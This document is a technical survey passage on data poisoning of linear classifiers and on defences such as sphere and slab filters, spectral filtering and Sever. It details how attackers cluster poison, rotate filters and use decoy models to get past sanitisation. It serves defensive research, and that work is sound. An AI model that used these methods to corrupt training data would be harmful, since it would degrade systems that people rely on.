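Suya and colleagues tested the sphere and slab filter on three datasets. On MNIST 1–7, they raised the poison fraction to 10% because 3% did too little damage to make a defence worth testing. The filter cut the added error from 7.7 points to 1.0, and Sep/Size rose from 0.23 to 0.43. The filter also doubled the clean error, from 1.2% to 2.4%, but total error was still much lower than without it. On Dogfish at 3% poison, the filter roughly halved the added error, to 4.3 points.

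Enron gained much less. Its Sep/Size rose from 0.01 to 0.11, a larger proportional gain than on either of the other datasets, yet the poison still raised its error from 3.2% to 28.8%. The poison does far less harm to Dogfish without any filter, even though Sep/Size there is below 0.11. This is probably because Enron's Sep/SD stayed at 1.18. Many honest e-mails lie close to the boundary, so even a small shift misclassifies a lot of them. The same problem would limit any filter that only restricts how extreme the poison can be, including an oracle.

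### What better features can change

A defender who can't improve the filter enough may be able to represent the data with different features. According to the theory, data is easier to defend when its features place the classes far apart and keep each class compact, as long as they don't give the attacker a wider range of scores.

To test this, Suya and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10 and used their internal features to train linear classifiers that separate trucks from ships. They compared LeNet, a small early network, with versions of the deeper ResNet18 saved at different stages of its training. The features of the poisoned points had to stay within the ranges seen in clean data. Features from deeper and longer-trained networks had higher values of both ratios, and poisoning added less error to the classifiers trained on them. The correlation between each ratio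 and the added error was −0.98.

The networks in that test had already trained on pictures of trucks and ships, an advantage a defender may not have. When the researchers left those two classes out of the networks' training, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. Longer training was still associated with less damage. The exact correlations mean little because there were only a handful of networks, but the direction was the same in both tests.

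The defender also has to trust the data used to train the network, since these experiments assume that nobody poisoned it. Good features don't remove the need for a filter. Dogfish uses features from a strong network and has a high Sep/SD, but its Sep/Size is only 0.05, and it remained vulnerable until the defender restricted the attacker.

### What separation and constraint size leave unexplained

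The ratios do not predict how much error an attack will add, and there is no rule for combining them when they conflict. For example, Dogfish has a higher Sep/SD than MNIST 4–9 but a lower Sep/Size, and the theory gives no way to tell which dataset an attack would harm more.

Adult fits the pattern only because of how the researchers measured it. Its Sep/SD is 9.65, the highest of all the datasets, when misclassified points are left out, but only 1.45 when they are included, close to Enron's 1.15 on the same basis. Suya and colleagues argue for leaving these points out because added error can come only from points the model used to get right. This is reasonable, but a measure so sensitive to one choice needs testing on more datasets with a high clean error.

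The ratios also depend on the learner, and they do not reliably predict the damage from poisoning when the learners differ. With 3% poison, published attacks added 9.6 points of error to a small neural network on the full MNIST collection and 13.7 points to ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Yet both ratios, calculated from the networks' features, were higher for CIFAR-10, which should have meant a smaller increase in error than on MNIST.

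In 2022, Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed a more general account, the Lethal Dose Conjecture. According to it, the number of poisoned points that any learner can tolerate is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs to get a given prediction right. Suya and colleagues object that this number of examples is usually unknown. It also stays the same when the attacker can use more extreme inputs, whereas their pixel experiment showed that such inputs can multiply the damage. The conjecture covers attacks on single predictions by an attacker who may also edit or delete data, so they expect it to exaggerate the danger from attacks that only add points and must damage many predictions at once.

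Later work has applied parts of this analysis to other attackers. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) also assumes two normally distributed classes, but it considers data with many features and a backdoor attacker, so its theory does not describe the worst case for average error.

Other researchers measure the vulnerability of individual predictions. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers an attacker who can change only training labels and wants to alter the prediction for one test point. Even for linear classifiers, finding a dataset's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The paper instead computes bounds on robustness, which it does quickly for many public datasets.

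Some points in a dataset are much harder to attack than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) finds that the difficulty also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. It recommends reporting an attack's success on the test points that are hardest to poison, because an average over randomly chosen points is less informative about what the attack can do.

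## What if the poison also moves the filter?

A data-dependent filter computes the class centroids from clean and poisoned points together. Each poisoned point pulls the centroid of its class towards itself, so the filter can keep poison that it would have removed using the true centroid. Steinhardt and colleagues found that this can turn a dataset that looked safe into one that an attacker can badly damage.

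### A centroid that follows the poison

The earlier classifier with one weight, whose clean points all lie at +1 or −1, shows how this happens. Suppose the attacker puts all εn poisoned points at one position x and labels them +1. There are n/2 honest points with that label, so the defender computes the centroid as

```
μ̂ = (n/2 + εn·x) / (n/2 + εn) = (1 + 2εx) / (1 + 2ε)
```

The distance from the poison to this centroid is

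```
|x − μ̂| = |x − 1| / (1 + 2ε)
```

The filter keeps the poison if this is at most the radius r. The poison can therefore lie up to r(1 + 2ε) from the true centroid. With r = 0.9, this gives:

| Poison fraction | Reach around the true centroid | Worst position with label +1 | Bound on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| any, fixed filter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.954 | 0.046 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 1.008 | −0.008 | 0.06 |
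| 0.3 | 1.44 | −0.44 | 0.43 |

The bound stops being zero when the reach passes 1, because the poison can then cross to the wrong side of zero. The reach equals 1 when 1 + 2ε = 1/0.9, at a poison fraction of about 5.6%. Below that, one model still fits everything that passes the filter, but it needs a larger weight θ, about 22 at a poison fraction of 3%, compared with 10 for the fixed filter.

At a poison fraction of 0.3, the bound is 0.3 × 1.44 = 0.432. Splitting the poison between the two classes would have less effect, because the reach in each class grows only with the poison in that class.

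The clean loss, however, stays at zero, so the whole 0.43 is loss on poisoned points. Lowering θ from 1 would raise the clean loss at a rate of 1 and reduce the poison loss at a rate of only 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.13, so training still ends with θ at 1 or higher.

A moving filter can also discard honest points. The estimated centroid moves by up to 2εr, so at a poison fraction above 0.5 the honest points at +1 can end up outside the radius. At a fraction of 0.56, poison at −0.908 pushes them out. The defender is left with the honest negative points and the poison, and training reverses the sign of the weight. The clean loss is then about 2.1, which exceeds the bound of 1.07 because the bound assumes that the defender keeps every clean point. This is an extreme case, since the attack needs more poison than there are honest points in the class.

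### Reducing the attack to four points

With a fixed filter, the worst response to a given model is εn copies of a single point. This may not hold when the poison also moves the filter. The attacker may then want some points for their loss and others for their effect on the centroids, and so has to choose all the points together.

Steinhardt and colleagues first replace the poisoned set with a probability distribution π, which can put any weights on any labelled points. Their bound for a model θ becomes

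```
Ũ(θ) = C(θ) + ε × max over π of the average loss of π under θ

subject to: every point in π passes the filter that the clean data
            and π together produce
```

In general this maximum is hard to find. For an SVM with sphere and slab filters, Steinhardt and colleagues show that it can always be reached with a π supported on at most four points.

If π contains two points with the same label and positive hinge loss, we can replace both with their weighted average. The class centroid doesn't move, so the filter stays the same. The average loss doesn't change either, because the hinge loss is linear wherever it is positive. The new point also passes the filter, because the allowed region for each class is convex once the centroids are given. The same argument works for two points with zero loss. Each class therefore needs at most one poisoned point with positive loss and one with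 zero loss.

Let x_a and x_b be these two points in class y, with weights π_a and π_b, and let p_y be the share of clean points in that class. The estimated centroid is

```
μ̂_y = [p_y μ_y + ε(π_a x_a + π_b x_b)] / [p_y + ε(π_a + π_b)]
```

(The formula printed in the paper has no ε, which appears to be a slip.)

### A semidefinite program on a 7 × 7 matrix

With the weights fixed, the problem involves seven vectors: the four poisoned points, the two clean centroids and θ. The filter's constraints and the loss depend only on the inner products among these vectors. For example, the squared distance from a poisoned point to its estimated centroid expands into inner products among that point, the clean centroid and the other poisoned point in its class.

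Steinhardt and colleagues therefore search for the 7 × 7 matrix G of these inner products instead of the points themselves. G is symmetric, so it has 28 distinct entries. Six are already known because they involve only the clean centroids and θ. For fixed weights, the loss and all the constraints are linear in the entries of G.

G must also be positive semidefinite, which means that zᵀGz is never negative for any vector z. A symmetric matrix is a table of inner products between real vectors exactly when it meets this condition. The problem of maximising a linear function of a matrix under this condition and linear constraints is called a semidefinite program, and standard software can solve it. G stays the same size however many features the data has. A short calculation turns the solver's G back into four points, as long as the data has enough dimensions.

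The four weights add up to 1, so three of them are free. If the weights were also unknowns in the program, the constraints would contain products of unknowns and would no longer be linear. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore draw the weights at random many times, solve the program for each draw and keep the highest loss.

### The guarantees that no longer hold

For every θ, the exact value of Ũ(θ) is still an upper bound on M, since allowing any distribution only gives the attacker more options. But Proposition 1, which limited the gap between the bound and the candidate attack, no longer applies.

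That result relied on the attacker being able to mix attacks. In the one-dimensional example with a poison fraction of 0.3, the attacker can put all the poison at −0.44 or all of it at 2.44, and either attack passes the filter. If half goes to each position, the pulls on the centroid cancel and it stays at 1. Both groups are then 1.44 away from it, and the filter discards them all. Because the attacker can't always mix, moving second can be an advantage, and the bound may stay above the loss of the best attack however long the algorithm runs.

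Random sampling can also miss the weights with the highest loss, so the computed value can fall below Ũ(θ) and may not be an upper bound. With only three free weights, a large sample should come close to the true maximum, but Steinhardt and colleagues don't bound the error.

"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" uses the same algorithm as before despite these problems. In each round, the algorithm draws εn points from the distribution it has found, and it keeps the most damaging of the resulting attacks. The method lacks rigorous guarantees, but the paper reports that it often produces good bounds and attacks.

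### Forty per cent error on handwritten digits

With the oracle filter, none of the attacks had pushed the error on the two image datasets above 4%. When the defender estimates the centroids from the poisoned data, a poison fraction of 0.3 has these effects:

| Dataset | Test hinge loss, clean | Test hinge loss, poisoned | Test error, clean | Test error, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1% | 40% |
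| Dogfish | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1% | 22% |

The error on MNIST-1-7 is far above the 7% that the certificate allows with the oracle filter. The two results are consistent because the certificate covers only a filter that the poison can't move.

Small amounts of poison do much less damage. At poison fractions up to 0.05, the maximum training loss on MNIST-1-7 is 0.12, which would limit the error to roughly 12% if the usual approximations hold and the random sampling has not missed a much worse attack. Steinhardt and colleagues consider both image datasets still certified as resilient at these fractions.

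### How the attack rotates the slab

In the most damaging attack on MNIST-1-7, nearly all the poison is in one place, far beyond the centroid of the opposite class. The slab should exclude such a point but doesn't, because it measures position along the line between the two estimated centroids, and the poison has changed the direction of that line.

An example in two dimensions shows how. The true centroids are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the classes are equally common, the sphere's radius is 5 and the slab's limit is 4. At a poison fraction of 0.3, the attacker puts all the poison at one position with the label +1. The table compares two positions, both well past the negative centroid:

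| Position of the poison | Estimated positive centroid | Distance (limit 5) | Slab score (limit 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−5, 0) | (−0.625, 0) | 4.4 | 6.0 | discarded |
| (−5, 3) | (−0.625, 1.125) | 4.8 | 3.9 | kept |

Both positions have a slab score of 28 and lie outside the sphere when measured from the true centroids. The poison at (−5, 0) pulls the estimated centroid far enough to pass the sphere test but still fails the slab test. Moving the poison sideways by 3 units also moves that centroid sideways, which rotates the line between the centroids by about 39 degrees. Along the rotated line, the poison is much closer to its own centroid.

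The estimated centroids are also only 1.8 units apart, while the true ones are 4 units apart, so the same slab limit now allows a larger offset. A clean point at (2, 0) still passes both tests.

### How far an attacker can drag a centroid

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) had already studied the pull on a centroid in network security. Its detector learns the centroid of normal traffic, raises an alarm at anything further away than r, and updates the centroid with the new traffic it accepts. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious request that lies outside the sphere of radius r.

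The attacker's best move is to send a point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the malicious request. The detector accepts the point and the centroid moves slightly, so the next point can lie a little further out. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the displacement D, which is the distance the centroid has moved in that direction divided by the sphere's radius r.

How fast D grows depends on what the detector remembers. If it started with n points and never forgets any, then after i poisoned points

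```
D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)
```

With n = 1,000, moving the centroid by three radii takes about 19,100 poisoned points. Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006. But a detector that remembers everything adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic. If it instead keeps a fixed window of n points and removes their average at each update, then

```
D = i/n
```

and 3,000 points are enough. Removing a random point gives the same result on average, and removing the oldest point is no safer. Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the point nearest to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data. In simulations, the centroid still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions.

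These results assume that the attacker controls all the traffic during the attack. If honest traffic keeps arriving, it pulls the centroid back. Suppose each new point is poisoned with probability ν. In units of r/n, the poison pushes the centroid outwards by ν per step on average, and the honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)D. The two balance at

```
D = ν / (1 − ν)
```

The expected displacement cannot exceed this value, however long the attack lasts. The ratio ν/(1 − ν) is the number of poisoned points per honest point, which is the poison fraction ε. The same rule applies to the one-dimensional classifier, where the positive class had 2ε poisoned points per honest point, so its centroid could move by 2ε radii.

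The formula assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. In practice, some honest points fall outside the sphere as it moves, and they stop pulling the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector rejects more than a share α of honest traffic, it returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a time. The expected displacement is then at most

```
(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))
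```

With ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058. The journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012), also concludes that an unconstrained attacker can succeed, but that suitable constraints strictly limit the attacker's gain.

Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on real web requests and 20 types of exploit. They calculated that the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For one exploit with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, as predicted. However, the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere, so moving the sphere a small distance was enough to let them in.

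The setting also differs from Steinhardt and colleagues' because the detector has one class and no slab, and the attacker wants it to accept one chosen input. A limit on how far a centroid moves does not directly limit the test error of a classifier trained on the filtered data.

### Why distance is a weak test with many features

A displacement of 0.03 radii can be large when the data has many features, because the radius has to grow with their number. With d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the radius has to be about √d, or 100 for 10,000 features. At a poison fraction of 0.03, an attacker who puts all the poison 100 units away in one direction can move the mean by about 2.9, or almost three standard deviations in that direction. No poisoned point need be further from the true mean than a typical honest one. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust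 Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, note that the mean can be off by the order of ε√d even after the defender removes the obvious outliers. Their ε is the corrupted share of the full dataset, and their attacker may replace honest points as well as add false ones. For small values, ε is nearly the same as the poison fraction.

Some familiar alternatives to the mean have the same problem. If a defender estimates each feature separately with a robust method such as the median, each estimate might be off by about ε, and over d features these errors combine to about ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can be off by a similar amount. The Tukey median resists corruption better, but the fastest known algorithms for it take time exponential in d.

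### Looking for a direction with too much variance

Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid the factor √d by examining the spread of the data in each direction. If a few points move the mean a long way, many of them must lie far out in roughly the same direction, and this increases the variance there. For honest data with a known variance of 1 in every direction, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the data and find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
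2. If the difference is small enough, return the ordinary mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies along that direction, discard points that are too far out, and start again.

This is called spectral filtering because the first step uses the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are also known as its spectrum.

In the example with 10,000 features, the poison raises the variance in its direction from 1 to about 284. A defender who looks along that direction can also easily recognise a poisoned point, because it lies 100 standard deviations from the true mean, while an honest point is rarely more than 3 or 4 away.

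To avoid detection, the attacker has to keep the variance down. Suppose the poison may at most double it. At a poison fraction of 0.03, the poisoned points can then be at most about 6 units from the clean mean, and they can move the mean by at most about 0.18 instead of 2.9. This limit doesn't depend on the number of features.

For Gaussian data with unknown mean and covariance, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can recover the distribution with an error of at most the order of

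```
ε × (log(1/ε))^(3/2)
```

The error is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the true and estimated distributions. It doesn't increase with d, but the number of samples needed does, roughly as d²/ε². For the Enron data, with 5,166 features and ε = 0.03, d²/ε² is about 30 billion. The actual requirement also depends on constants and logarithmic factors, but this figure shows that the theorem guarantees little for 4,137 e-mails. The theorem also assumes Gaussian data, and word counts aren't Gaussian.

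### Sever: filtering by gradients

A robust estimate of the centroids could make a real filter behave more like the oracle. That would still not protect the film reviews, where an attack nearly doubled the error despite the oracle filter. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the spectral test to each point's effect on training instead of to the points themselves.

The gradient of a point's loss shows how strongly, and in which direction, that point pulls on the weights. When training ends at a minimum, these pulls balance. To have a large effect on the result, the poisoned points need large gradients that point in similar directions, and this makes the gradients vary unusually in those directions. Sever searches for that variation:

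```
Repeat:
  1. Train on the remaining points to obtain weights w.
  2. Compute the gradient g_i of each point's loss at w.
  3. Subtract the average gradient ḡ from each g_i.
  4. Find v, the direction in which the centred gradients vary most.
  5. Give each point the score  τ_i = ((g_i − ḡ) · v)².
  6. Remove points with the highest scores.
Stop when step 6 removes nothing, and return w.
```

In the version with a proof, step 6 removes nothing if the total score is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws a random cutoff between zero and the highest score and removes every point whose score is at or above the cutoff. The experiments use a simpler rule that removes a fixed share of the points each round, for a fixed number of rounds.

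The guarantee has two main conditions. First, at every w, the gradients of the honest points must have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Second, their average must be within σ√ε of the true expected gradient. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns weights at which the expected loss on clean data is nearly flat, so no small change in the weights could lower it at a rate above the order of σ√ε. If the loss is convex, the expected loss is also close to its minimum. When the weights lie within a region of radius r and the training procedure is exact, the excess over that minimum is at most of order σ√ε × r.

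None of these expressions contains d, although data with many features may have a larger σ. The theorem also covers non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, but for these it guarantees only a point where the loss is nearly flat, which may be a poor model.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a more specific result for the hinge loss under different conditions, which are that the features have limited variance in every direction and that not too many points lie near any one hyperplane. With roughly d/ε examples, the excess loss is then at most on the order of ε^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, ε^(1/4) is about 0.32, which is large compared with the small hinge losses on the clean image data. The theorem doesn't give the constants, so it can't certify a particular error rate for the Enron filter.

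### Testing Sever on spam and drug data

Diakonikolas and colleagues only added points in their experiments, so ε is the poison fraction as usual. For the Enron data, they generated attacks with the method of Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, using 96 settings. They compared Sever with no defence and with five other defences, including filters based on distance from the mean, loss and gradient size.

At a poison fraction of 0.01, the worst attack against each defence raised the error from 3% to 7.34% with Sever, and to between 13.43% and 20.48% with the alternatives. No single attack defeated all the alternatives, but each alternative failed badly against at least one attack.

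At a poison fraction of 0.03, Sever's worst error was 13.53%. Of the 48 attacks that Diakonikolas and colleagues examined, 42 led to an error of at most 7%. The other six exploited a weakness of the hinge loss. A poisoned point that the model already fits with enough margin has zero loss and zero gradient, so Sever can't detect its influence. After the first rounds removed other poison, the retrained model no longer fitted these points, and their outlier scores rose. With three rounds of filtering instead of two, the error was at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

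The other main test used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict the activity of potential drugs. The attack tries to make every weight zero. Let S be the sum of y·x over all honest examples, which measures how the features relate to the answers. The attacker adds m copies of the point

```
x = S / (αm),   y = −β
```

These copies add −(β/α)S to the sum. If α = β, the total is zero, so the best weights are also zero and the model learns nothing from the features. The attacker can then adjust α and β separately to get past a particular filter.

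With 10% poison, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without poison. Most of the other filters did worse than using no filter. They removed mainly honest points, which gave the poison more influence.

These results support filtering by gradients, but they only test particular attacks. On the spam data, Diakonikolas and colleagues chose the settings that hurt Sever most, but the attack method came from earlier work on other filters. An attacker who deliberately spread the poison's gradients over many directions might do more damage. The defender in these experiments also had an advantage, since the share of points removed depended on the true poison fraction, which a real defender would have to guess.

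## How much harm can poison do after passing the filter?

The attack that raised the error on handwritten digits to 40% needed a poison fraction of 0.3, which was enough to rotate the slab. With a tenth as much poison, the attacker can hardly move the class centroids, so the filter stays nearly the same and the damage has to come from points that pass it. Koh and colleagues still raised the test error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on the Enron e-mails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews by adding 3% poison.

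The attacker in the experiments does not know which of five filters the defender will use: sphere, slab, training loss, subspace or nearest neighbours. The researchers tested each poisoned dataset against each filter separately, with the filter discarding 5% of each class, and took the lowest of the five test errors as the result. On Enron, adding 124 e-mails increased the number of mistakes in a test set of 1,035 from about 30 to about 245.

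The IMDB result is higher than the 23% that Steinhardt and colleagues reached in 2017, but the two are not directly comparable because the 2017 filter used the true centroids, combined the sphere with the slab, and had much stricter thresholds.

### Older attacks against the five filters

None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past all five filters. They adapted Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's label-flip method to add mislabelled copies of test e-mails, and tested it against only the sphere filter. With 3% poison, it raised the error on the Enron data by 2 percentage points.

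They also ran the gradient search that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov introduced, adding a step that moves each point back inside the feasible set. Without that step, the filters would have caught the poison easily. Even with it, the attack never raised the Enron error above 10%. The search starts from many different e-mails and improves each one separately, so the finished points often lie far apart and look unusual.

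### Why clustered poison looks normal

A few added points can strongly affect some filters. The nearest-neighbour filter is the simplest example, since any group of more than five poisoned points in one place passes it.

The subspace filter has a similar weakness. Suppose all the training e-mails have vectors of the same length, and the attacker puts 124 poisoned ones in a single new direction. That direction accounts for 2.9% of the data's total squared length, which is probably enough for the filter to treat it as one of the main directions. If the attacker instead put each poisoned e-mail in its own new direction, at right angles to the others, each direction would account for only about 0.02%, and the filter could leave all 124 out of its main directions.

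Clustering also helps poison pass the training-loss filter. Fitting one strange e-mail reduces the total training loss only a little, but if there are 124 copies, one change to the weights can remove the loss on all of them. The filter then keeps them because their loss is low.

The sphere and slab defences are harder to evade in this way because a small amount of poison barely moves a centroid. The attacker therefore treats their limits as constraints and looks for the most harmful points inside them. Koh and colleagues found that recomputing these limits as the poison changed added only a few percentage points to the error on Enron, so most of the damage came from points the filter already allowed.

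In a comparison of the filters, the nearest-neighbour and subspace filters did not reduce the damage done by the attacks. The slab and training-loss filters each lowered the error on Enron by a few percentage points.

Koh and colleagues argue that if a defender deletes repeated points, an attacker can add a little random noise to each copy so that the copies are no longer identical but stay clustered.

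### Two locations are enough

Crowding all the poison together might be expected to weaken it. Koh and colleagues prove that for two common learners it does not:

```
If    the feasible set F is fixed,
      the allowed points of each class form a convex set, and
      the learner is a two-class SVM or logistic regression
      with a penalty on large weights,

then  for any model that N poisoned points in F can produce,
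      at most N poisoned points at two locations,
      one per class, can produce the same model.
```

The number of copies at each location may have to be a fraction, which makes little difference when there are many points. The proof also assumes that the strength of the penalty does not depend on the number of training points.

For an SVM, the idea of the proof is to replace the poison in each class with copies of its average:

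1. Each training point pulls on the weights with a force equal to minus the gradient of its loss. At the trained model θ̂, the pulls of the clean data, the poison and the penalty add up to zero. The penalised loss has only one minimum, so any other poison with the same total pull also leads to θ̂.
2. Under the hinge loss, a point pulls with yx if y⟨θ̂, x⟩ is below 1. If it is above 1, the point has no pull and the attacker can leave it out.
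3. The attacker replaces the remaining poisoned points of a class with the same number of copies of their average. The total pull stays the same. The average passes the filter because the allowed set is convex, and its y⟨θ̂, x⟩ is still below 1.

For example, suppose θ̂ is (0.2, 0.1) and the positive poison consists of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). Their scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and their pulls add up to (3, 3). Three copies of (1, 1) have a score of 0.3 each and the same total pull. Points with y⟨θ̂, x⟩ exactly 1 can pull with any fraction of yx, which is one reason the theorem needs fractional copies.

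In logistic regression, how strongly a point pulls depends on its score, so the proof uses a weighted average and shows that this needs no more copies than before. The same argument applies to other losses that depend only on y⟨θ, x⟩ and whose curvature meets certain conditions. For an SVM with k classes, k(k − 1) distinct points are enough.

Steinhardt and colleagues needed up to four points because their attacker could use points with zero loss to move the centroids. Those points don't help the attacker if the filter is fixed. Real filters move with the centroids, but Koh and colleagues argue that collapsing the poison into two clusters usually moves them in the attacker's favour.

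Word counts break the convexity condition because they must be whole numbers. If "prize" appears once in one text and not at all in another, its average count is one half. For text, the researchers therefore used random rounding, as in the 2017 attack. Rounding scatters the points again, so they repeated each rounded point two or three times.

### Poison that the model learns to fit

A poisoned point can only do harm if the model changes in response to it. Let θ_c be the model trained on clean data alone. Without a penalty on the weights, training on the poisoned data gives a model θ̂ whose total loss is no higher than that of θ_c:

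```
C(θ̂) + P(θ̂)  ≤  C(θ_c) + P(θ_c)

so    C(θ̂) − C(θ_c)  ≤  P(θ_c) − P(θ̂)
```

The total loss on the clean data can therefore rise by no more than the total loss on the poisoned points falls. At a poison fraction of 0.03, raising the average clean loss by 0.3 requires the average loss on the poisoned points to fall by at least 10. The most harmful poisoned points have a very high loss under the clean model and a low loss under the poisoned model.

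This explains why discarding high-loss points may not help, since the model the defender uses to calculate the loss may already fit the poison. Diakonikolas and colleagues confirmed in their own experiments that coordinated outliers often have lower loss than the honest data, although Steinhardt co-wrote both papers, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

It also explains why the candidate attack from the 2017 bound is weak at small poison fractions. The attack maximises C(θ̂) + P(θ̂), so a loss on the poison counts as much as a loss on the clean data. It may therefore choose points that the model never fits, as in the earlier example with one weight. The training-loss filter also catches such high-loss points easily, and on Enron it limited the 2017 attack to an error of 10.0%. That attack used an improved rounding method, and the original version is weaker.

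To correct this, Koh and colleagues first chose a "decoy", a model with high test error that still fits most of the clean training data. They then ran the 2017 algorithm again but allowed only poison that the decoy fits well. This steers training towards the decoy and keeps the final loss on the poison low. Against the same five filters, the error rose to 23.7%.

The wide gap on Enron between the 2017 bound and the observed damage was therefore partly due to a weak attack, not only to a bound that was too high. Even a small duality gap would not have ruled out a weak attack, because another attack might cause much higher test error despite a lower training loss, while staying below the bound.

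The new attacks show that poison can do more damage than defenders knew, but they do not lower the upper bound. Koh and colleagues leave open whether decoys could help tighten that bound and whether a certificate could cover the training-loss filter.

### Three attacks compared

The min-max attack is an improved version of the 2017 algorithm. The influence attack improves on the older gradient search by using only two distinct points, a smoothed loss and better rounding. The KKT attack starts from a decoy and solves for poison that would make training produce that decoy. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the equations that hold at a minimum.

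| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% on Enron | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | not run | 286 minutes | needs no decoy | slow; transfers least well |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds | very fast | needs a good decoy |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes | handles many classes | needs a good decoy; can only raise average error |

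These figures are for attacks planned against a filter that stays fixed. When Koh and colleagues updated the filter during the influence attack, the error it caused on Enron rose to about 21%, closing most of the gap with the more damaging attacks. The difference between the KKT and min-max attacks is small, and random rounding also affects the results.

Even with a graphics processor, the influence attack took hundreds of times as long as the KKT attack, and it was too slow to run on IMDB. Because the KKT attack is so much faster, a defender should not count on the difficulty of the bilevel problem to deter attackers.

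### Regularisation

Strengthening regularisation, the penalty on large weights, generally raised test error when Koh and colleagues attacked the sphere filter, even though regularisation limits how much any one training point can change the model. They planned their attacks for a penalty strength λ of 0.09 and varied the defender's λ from 0.009 to 0.9.

The same poison passed the sphere in every run, so the change must come from how the model learned from it. Koh and colleagues suggest that a strongly regularised model cannot fit both the poison and the clean data. Suppose the poisoned e-mails contain a rare word. A model with a weak penalty might fit them by giving that word a large weight, without changing how it treats ordinary mail. A strong penalty discourages large weights, so training may change the weights of common words instead.

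The effect of a stronger penalty depends on the attack and the filter. At λ = 0.009, the influence attack caused an error below 10% against the sphere filter, but the min-max attack still caused 22%. A stronger penalty can also help the training-loss filter by stopping the model from fitting some of the poison, which the filter can then remove.

A later study found that regularisation can help if the defender chooses its strength, λ, well. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* that experiments with a constant λ are too pessimistic. In their experiments on logistic regression and neural networks, the defender sets λ using a small trusted dataset, and the attacker knows this. The chosen λ rises with the amount of poison, and the stronger penalty reduces the damage. If λ is fixed in advance, a high value lowers accuracy when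 there is no attack, and a low value leaves the model vulnerable to poisoning.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that their results are not directly comparable with those on Enron because the assumptions about the attacker differ. Their defender also has trusted data, unlike the defender in the Enron experiments. Together, the two studies suggest that increasing λ without trusted data is not a reliable defence.

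### When the attacker misjudges the defender

The attacks assume that the defender trains an SVM to the exact minimum of its training loss. To see what happens when this assumption is wrong, Koh and colleagues gave the same poisoned e-mails to a defender who used logistic loss instead of hinge loss. In another test, the defender kept the hinge loss but made only one pass through the data with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after single examples or small batches.

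In both cases, the attacks remained effective against four of the five filters, but the training-loss filter reduced the damage considerably. To get past it, the attacker has to predict which points the final model will fit, and this prediction fails if the defender trains differently than the attacker expected.

The defender cannot rely on the attacker being unsure how the model will be trained, because the attacker can leave a margin for error by choosing poison with an even lower expected loss. Koh and colleagues recommend testing defences against such cautious attacks. The min-max attack already used a cautious limit on loss, which may be why changes in λ affected it least.

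### Later attacks and filters

Later work has mostly strengthened the case against simple outlier filters. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) presents an attack that steers training towards a chosen model by adding poison points one at a time. If the loss is convex and the learner uses suitable regularisation, the trained model provably approaches the target as the number of poison points grows. For the same amount of poison, the attack gets closer to the target than the KKT attack but raises average error by only about as much. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of points needed to reach a given target. This bound helps in judging an attack on that target, but it does not limit the damage from other targets.

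Suya and colleagues criticise the 2017 and 2018 evaluations for producing some invalid poisoned points. An attack made of impossible inputs could exaggerate the danger. Suya and colleagues' own attacks also did serious damage on Enron despite a sphere and slab filter, but this does not fully answer the objection, because their limits on each feature do not guarantee whole-number word counts either.

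*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) argues that these defences are weak because they assume poison lies far from clean data. Koh and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated detector would solve the problem. Even a detector with a perfect model of the clean data could fail, because many plausible-looking points can together shift an average a long way, as in the earlier example with 10,000 features.

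They see more promise in changing how the model learns. If the defender could minimise the number of errors directly, which is difficult, a poison fraction of 0.03 could add at most 3 percentage points to the error on the clean training data. The Enron attack added about 21 points to the test error. Sever, which keeps the usual loss, did better on Enron than the simple filters at this poison fraction, but the error still rose to more than four times its clean level.

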